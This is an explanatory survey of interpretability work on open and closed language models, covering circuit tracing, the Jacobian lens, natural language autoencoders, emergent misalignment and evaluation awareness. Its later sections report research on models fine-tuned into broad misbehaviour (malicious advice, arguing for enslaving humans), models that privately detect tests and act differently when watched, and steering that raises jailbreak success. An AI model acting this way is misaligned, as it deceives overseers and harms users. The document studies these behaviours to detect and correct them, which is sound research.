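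Some open models may also have learned from closed ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 falls short on cyber exploits despite its strong scores elsewhere. Distillation trains a model to produce the same text without requiring the same computation, so an open model could be less similar to a closed one than its outputs suggest. The smaller R1 versions partly illustrate this. DeepSeek trained them to write like R1, but the answer became readable at a different point in their reasoning. They also differ from R1 in size and architecture, so the training method may not be the cause.

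These models may learn similar solutions because nearly all of them are transformers trained to predict much the same public text. Barez and colleagues found fair support for shared algorithms and weaker support for shared representations. *VERS* (2026), on steering reasoning models, cites several 2025 papers that pursue the stronger claim of shared representations, including *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* and *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Another of the cited papers proposes using small models to steer large ones.

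If two models' representations differ by a simple transformation such as a rotation, a researcher can estimate it by running both models on the same text and fitting a matrix that maps one set of activations to the other. A probe or steering vector from the first model could then be transferred to the second. But fitting the matrix requires activations from both models, which outsiders can get for K3 and R1 but not for Claude. They therefore can't test whether this kind of transfer works from an open model to a closed one, even if there is strong evidence that it works among open models.

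### The dispute over releasing weights

The abilities that make an open model a good substitute for a closed one can also make its release dangerous. Safeguards on open models are easy to remove, and a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or offensive cyber operations. An Epoch AI report from 29 October 2026 describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

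The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers a disagreement over whether open models help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that they do, and his company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this argument overstated because attackers can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models reportedly did not cover open ones at the time.

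A limit on releases would cut interpretability researchers off from the strongest models first, since those are most likely to cross a danger threshold. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain available to anyone who had kept a copy. But closed models would keep improving, and the lag of four to seven months would grow each month without a new release.

AISI lists safety research among the benefits of open weights, including some work by its own Model Transparency team, and points out that a provider cannot alter or retire a model that users hold themselves. This stability matters for replication. If someone finds a latent in K3 this year, others will still be able to test it in five years, by which time a closed model may have been retired.

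Developers have options between full release and none. AISI points to possible safeguards in how they train, audit and give access to open models, though it says that no current approach guarantees safety. If a developer could keep dangerous cyber knowledge out of a model during training, researchers could still study its reasoning, refusals and deception, but not the missing skills. Hosting an unfiltered model's weights on a controlled server would let outside researchers study those skills too, provided they could still read activations and run interventions.

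## Methods published by Anthropic and rebuilt on open models

Anthropic publishes methods for studying a model's internals, along with results from Claude and often the code. Outside researchers can run the methods on open-weight models, but they cannot repeat the experiments on Claude.

The best-known of these methods is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to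 Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so the output alone cannot show which one Haiku used.

### Replacing the MLPs

Circuit tracing begins with a cross-layer transcoder, the type that Google released only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. At each layer ℓ, an encoder turns the residual stream **x** into a sparse list of latents **f**. The prediction of that layer's MLP output **y** uses the latents of this layer and of all earlier ones:

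$$\mathbf{f}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^{\ell'}$$

Because one latent can contribute to many layers, the graphs have shorter paths. On a small 18-layer research model, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

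The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a transcoder can replace the MLPs in the 18-layer model. They excluded the easiest prompts, and with the largest transcoder the model's most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the remaining ones.

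That is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the substitute model separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an uninterpretable "error node". They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute model gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder reaches the answer in the same way as Haiku.

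### From latents to a graph

Once those parts are fixed, each latent's score before its threshold is simply a sum of contributions from earlier latents, error nodes and the words of the prompt. The contribution of a source latent *s* to a later target *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here *f*ₛ is the source's strength, **d**ₛ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and **e**ₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix *J* describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry a vector from the source to the target. A single backward pass from the target gives all the contributions to it.

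This example applies the method to the Dallas prompt with invented numbers. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has strength 6 and each unit adds 0.5 to a "Texas" latent, for a contribution of 3. If an error node adds 1, the Texas latent's score is 4, and Dallas supplies three quarters of it. Now suppose the score for "Austin" gets 4 from the Texas latent, 2 from a latent that promotes naming a capital, 1 directly from Dallas and 1 from the error node. Texas then supplies half of the total, and the direct link from Dallas supplies an eighth. Through both routes, Dallas accounts for 1/8 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 1/2 of the influence on the answer.

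A real graph can have millions of arrows, so the program does this sum for every path at once. It takes the absolute value of each contribution, scales the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1, and collects the results in a matrix *A*. The total influence over paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The program then keeps enough of the most influential latents to account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the arrows that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 55 nodes left.

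In the invented example, the error node accounts for 1/8 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the influence. If the rest traces back to the prompt, the graph's replacement score is 0.75. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this measure to compare transcoders.

Researchers examine the remaining latents, label them, and group those with similar roles. In Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, one path ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Another ran from "capital" through latents that promote naming a capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku appears to use both two-step reasoning and a memorised link.

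### Checking the graph by intervention

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

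In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which latents represented California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas latents suppressed and the California ones activated, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the result is good evidence that the intermediate step of identifying the state affects the answer.

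Some successful interventions are less informative than this, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values over a range of layers, and within that range a latent's direct effect on another has to agree with the graph. The effects beyond that range and the change in the output are the real tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and chose the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push latents well below zero to change an answer.

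Their broader tests had mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching off the first latent. But when they disturbed both the 18-layer model and its substitute, the two models' responses were similar one layer later and then diverged. Graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains of steps.

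Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they also don't explain why the model attended to a particular earlier word. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku's graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the repeated "Aunt" that led the model back to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to include this step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and OpenMOSS later did the same for an open Qwen model.

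Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from that quarter.

### The open-source tracer

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version for internal use.

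The *circuit-tracer* library needs a transcoder for each model, and Anthropic did not release the one for Haiku. The library's PyPI page, which comes from a copy of the project, lists the open transcoders.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes, from Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million latents |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | about 524,000 latents |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none |
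| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | yes |

Neuronpedia reports that the library now also supports TopK transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained at Meta. The library can run the smallest models on a free cloud GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph takes seconds on the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one.

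Training a new cross-layer transcoder costs more, but a university group could afford it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for one with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 H100-hours for one with 5 million latents on the 9B model. At $2.50 an hour, the two would cost about $525 and $9,600.

### What other groups found

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of their work with the method and reported that replications had reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained differently from Haiku, showed the pattern that Anthropic had described in Haiku. On a reworded Dallas prompt, it activated Texas latents before those that promote "Austin", and it also had a shortcut.

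Other findings were new. Hanna and Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B reads the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. They found latents that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing these latents altered how the model continued the fragment. According to the joint account, though, behaviour in small models is often less exciting than what Anthropic found in Haiku.

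Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire found transcoder latents that help with this, some of which respond only to particular years. It also found one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This account of the mechanism differed somewhat from the earlier one, perhaps because training for sparsity favours narrow latents.

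In the joint work, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically. Skip connections improved reconstruction on GPT-2 without improving the replacement score, so a transcoder that predicts MLP outputs better does not necessarily produce a more complete graph.

Later papers have studied planning further. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates latents for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the second line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reports that latent planning emerges as models get larger. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), researchers have required that the latents in such claims both predict the word before the model writes it and affect whether the model writes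 it. Researchers spend much of their time grouping latents, and the same paper proposes a way to automate this.

Researchers outside Anthropic have also applied the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transcoders that help trace how the Gemma 3 4B chat model handles images and text together. Human experts still had to work out the final circuits from the graphs.

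### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in a paper on whether language models have a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while the rest stays automatic. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

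The Jacobian is a matrix of gradients that gives the change in each number at the end of the model for a small change in each number at an earlier layer. Leaving out normalisation, the lens averages it over many texts and applies the result to an activation **h**:

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell$$

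Here *W*ᵤ is the unembedding matrix, which scores the possible next tokens. The logit lens, which participants in the European NDIF trial often used, omits the averaged Jacobian and so treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Suppose a middle layer holds (3, 1), and the output directions for "web" and "spider" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens scores "web" 3 and "spider" 1, so it ranks "web" first. If the later layers on average swap the two entries, the J-lens converts (3, 1) to (1, 3) and ranks "spider" first.

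The lens picks out representations that the paper calls the J-space. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what the company calls "higher-order cognitive functions". The researchers had selected these representations because Claude could put them into words, so the evidence for a workspace comes from their other properties, such as their use in silent reasoning.

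Anthropic invited outside comments and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentators included Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who had helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey during the work, and that Anthropic revised its report partly in response. Most outsiders can't influence what Anthropic reports about Claude in this way.

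Others began reproducing the work on open models almost at once. By 10 July, Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens showed "spiders" as its top entry. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces another small example on an open model and notes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

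Users can swap one concept in the J-space for another. Lin and Chanin noticed that in smaller models it was easy to make the swap too strong, so it worked better over fewer layers. These demonstrations support the claim that open models hold unspoken intermediate concepts that the lens can read. They don't test the larger claim. Testing it would require removing the J-space from an open model and measuring which abilities the model loses.

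Fitting a lens requires little text. A script on Hugging Face uses 100 passages of at most 128 tokens each, or at most 12,800 tokens in total, a tiny fraction of what a dictionary needs. Each passage requires a gradient for every entry in the residual stream. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 entries, fitting the lens would take about 35 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Neuronpedia supplies ready-made lenses for 36 models, which its maintainers fitted with Anthropic's published library. The largest of these models is a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

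### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method in May. It uses a pair of models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

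$$\mathbf{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{explanation} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

The closer **ĥ** is to **h**, the better the explanation scores. Unlike an SAE's latents, the text needs no labelling afterwards.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

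The explanations can be wrong. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary, notes that editing an explanation changed Claude's output in specific examples, which is causal evidence only for those examples. It also warns against rewarding a model for explanations that look harmless, since the model could learn to satisfy the reader.

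Anthropic released its training code and a set of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for open models. A comment on instagraham's Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the two NLAs that Neuronpedia hosts, which read layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Each reads only that one layer, about two thirds of the way through its model, so users of the site can't use these NLAs to study other layers.

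Anthropic trained both of these, so using them is not an independent replication. Andy Xu came closer by training an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lin and Chanin found his NLA surprisingly good on simple concepts but could not reproduce poetry planning. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or the NLA may be too weak to detect the planning.

### Neuronpedia's part

Most outsiders get access to these three methods through Neuronpedia, which also hosts the released dictionaries and their labels. Visitors can make attribution graphs in a browser, and they had made over 7,000 by August 2025. For Gemma 2 2B, they can also change latents in the graph and see how the model's answer changes.

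Hosting everything on one site lets researchers combine the methods. When Lin and Chanin passed the directions of SAE latents to an NLA, its descriptions sometimes resembled the existing labels. They call the test "super unscientific", but the method offers a cheaper way to label latents and a way to check labels that another model wrote.

The site accepts dictionaries, lenses and NLAs from anyone who trains them. Adam Karvonen, for example, contributed SAEs for four Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Users can download the labels and activating passages in bulk, so studies that use them need not depend on the site staying online.

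Its live tools suit small studies better than large ones. The default limit for NLAs is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. Explaining every token in 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would take about 520 hours, or three weeks. Researchers can ask for a higher limit or run the released NLAs on their own hardware.

### What outsiders can check about Claude

Researchers who rebuild Anthropic's published methods on open models get a procedure, working code and a list of things to look for. Without the Haiku papers, few people would have thought to search a small Qwen model for planned rhyme words. Finding the mechanism there would make it more plausible that language models commonly develop it. Failing to find it wouldn't refute the claim about Haiku, because the smaller model may lack the ability.

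Anthropic published interactive graphs for many of its Haiku prompts, so readers can inspect the latents and dispute the labels. They cannot trace a new prompt, repeat an intervention, test the estimate that the method works on a quarter of prompts, or find out what happens on the rest. Readers cannot repeat or test the audit of Opus 4.6 either. According to the commentary site monkfrom.earth, Claude seemed aware of being tested on 26% of SWE-bench coding problems, but only Anthropic can recount the cases.

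Work on open models can still weaken a claim about Claude by exposing a fault in the method. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9 and others that estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues describe some of the latents on these paths as entries in a lookup table. But in open models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that numbers lie along a helix and that models add them by a kind of rotation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate latents. Haiku's apparent lookup table may therefore come partly from the transcoder, and checking this would require Haiku's raw activations on many different sums.

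## Two effects studied inside both closed and open models

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a closed model works like an open one. But for two effects, developers of closed models have published evidence from inside their own models, and outside researchers have looked for the same effects in open ones. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly. The other is evaluation awareness, a model's internal sign that it is being tested.

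### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and some argued for enslaving humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

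This experiment required only black-box access, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o through its interface. Explaining the result required the model's internals.

Most later studies use a version of the same test. Researchers ask the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of such answers.

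### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer and ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad training. For each latent *i*, they calculated the change in its average strength:

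$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned versions of the model and selected the 1,000 latents that had grown most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Of the ten latents that stood out, the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

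Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss on bad advice by making bad answers more likely, but it also affects answers on every other subject. Their experiments with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, support this account. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, although a reward gives the model far less information than a written example. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning.

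The toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

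OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents that weakened most during bad-advice training. The one that weakened most is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned version. Suppressing latents of this kind in the original model often had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

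### One direction in small open models

Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that the Turner team's 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

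Turner and colleagues could produce the effect by training a tiny addition to one weight matrix *W*, called a rank-1 adapter. It consists of two vectors, **a** and **b**, and leaves the original weights fixed. Leaving out a scaling factor, the matrix's output for an input **x** becomes

$$(W + \mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}^\top)\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

The adapter always adds the same direction, **b**, and the input determines only how much. Training in effect finds a steering vector and a rule for its strength, so a change along one direction at one place in the model can be enough to cause broad misalignment.

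Soligo and colleagues looked for such a direction without a dictionary. They took a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from models misaligned by different training made them more aligned. The researchers also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

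OpenAI found ten latents, while Soligo and colleagues found one general direction. The two results are compatible because the dictionary separates the latents, and subtracting averages combines them into one vector. Suppose a toxic latent points along (1, 0) and a sarcastic one along (0, 1), and misaligned answers average 3 more units of the first and 1 more of the second than aligned answers do. Subtracting the aligned average from the misaligned one gives (3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the toxic direction.

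### OpenAI's method on four open models

A group at the University of Bonn has come closest to repeating the GPT-4o study. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They used public dictionaries, including those from both Gemma Scope suites, to find the latents that changed most. They then steered each model with 25 to 39 selected latents.

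| Model | Highest misalignment rate after bad training | Strongest latent | Rate when steering the aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Models trained on good advice in the same subjects had misalignment rates below 0.5%. The Gemma 3 latent resembles OpenAI's toxic persona, since it also responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" character. The strongest latents in the other three models are less obviously similar.

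The results for latents that bad training weakened agree well with OpenAI's follow-up. In Llama, restoring a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut medical misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Similar interventions worked in Qwen and Gemma 2. But the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not reliably suppress it across all three subjects, whereas OpenAI's ten latents could both cause and suppress it.

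Vetter and colleagues favoured latents with labels about jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, partly because OpenAI had found such latents, so some of the resemblance to GPT-4o comes from how they searched. They also tested 50 random latents from the same pool in each of the three smaller models. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2% for random latents and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The labels therefore helped identify latents that affect behaviour, though only about a fifth of the chosen latents produced misalignment.

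Both studies also found that when training on human-written text caused misalignment, it caused incoherence too. Wang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, including vulnerable code and wrong mathematics. The Bonn group searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful latents. Training on these documents raised misalignment to at most 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. The question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text therefore seems to matter as well as the subject.

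### Shared components, and doubts about quick repair

Researchers can also trace the effect to individual components of an open model. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved that model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. With random rankings, the expected number would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

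Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misalignment rate before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three versions started from the same model, and the medical version generated all the answers used to find the misalignment directions. The shared heads are therefore good evidence about Qwen2.5-3B but little evidence about a model with a different architecture. Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o only at the level of latents and suggested that further progress might require studying circuits.

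Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add support for the idea that bad training amplifies something already present in the model. They could predict how aligned a model's answers to the test questions would be after bad training from activations recorded on those questions beforehand.

Researchers still disagree about how easily the effect can be undone. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after 40 examples of good financial advice. The recovered model also resisted further bad training.

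Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After matching the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again, and they report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also tracked a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. It appeared in the first phase of training but not in later ones, so it was not a consistent sign of misalignment. These experiments used one base model and mostly one dataset, and they don't show that answer length explains the recovery of GPT-4o. But they are a good reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

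*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, and finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways. OpenAI saw this in GPT-4o too, where versions trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. OpenAI's grader was stricter than the one Betley and colleagues used, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from most open-model studies.

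### Evaluation awareness inside Claude

Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. It compared the model's latents at different stages of training, using prompts that tempt the model to misbehave. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, latents for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* also mentions latents for fictional content and machine-generated text.

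When Anthropic suppressed these latents, Claude mentioned being tested less often and sometimes misbehaved more. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a scenario in which Claude manages a mine whose waste is poisoning villages. Without steering, Claude said the situation appeared to be a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, it continued to maximise production. However, none of these interventions made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

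Anthropic collected ten responses to each of 100 prompts to find out whether the latents matter when nobody is steering the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Suppressing a latent can therefore have a large effect even if its natural variation explains little of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also notes that the model need not be deceiving anyone, since signs of a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

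Anthropic's later evidence of unspoken evaluation awareness, in Claude Opus 4.6, came from natural language autoencoders. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the evidence indirectly. As expected, the autoencoders' explanations mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after a test was rewritten to be more realistic.

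Outside researchers can avoid this problem by building the behaviour into a model themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to write type hints, notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, mainly when it was being evaluated. The researchers therefore knew how the model should behave in ordinary use. They made a steering vector from the model before this training, and applying it made the trained model behave during tests as it would in deployment. This supports the method Anthropic used on Claude, although a habit added on purpose may be easier to remove than one that developed during ordinary training.

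### What probes find in open models

Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself suggest a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to use probes on activations instead. Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

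A model may appear to recognise tests when it is only recognising their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines this in open models. When the researchers changed the format of the prompts, the best AUROC for the models' own answers was 0.622, and even a neutral rewording made detection fail in 13 of 36 models. Probes on the activations could still tell tests from non-tests, with AUROC up to 0.86. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a model can carry signs of a test internally without mentioning them.

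The same study steered models with about 8 billion parameters at several layers at once. Steering towards "evaluation" made one model label every ordinary prompt in a test as an evaluation, while steering in random directions had no effect. Steering at a single layer had very little effect.

The effect on safety was the reverse of what Anthropic had found. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. In Claude, suppressing signs of a test sometimes increased misbehaviour. Anthropic mostly used a different kind of test, long scenarios with temptations to misbehave. That may not fully explain the discrepancy, because *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing test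 awareness also made that model more willing to help people misuse it. The vectors may capture somewhat different things in different models, or test awareness may affect safety differently in each.

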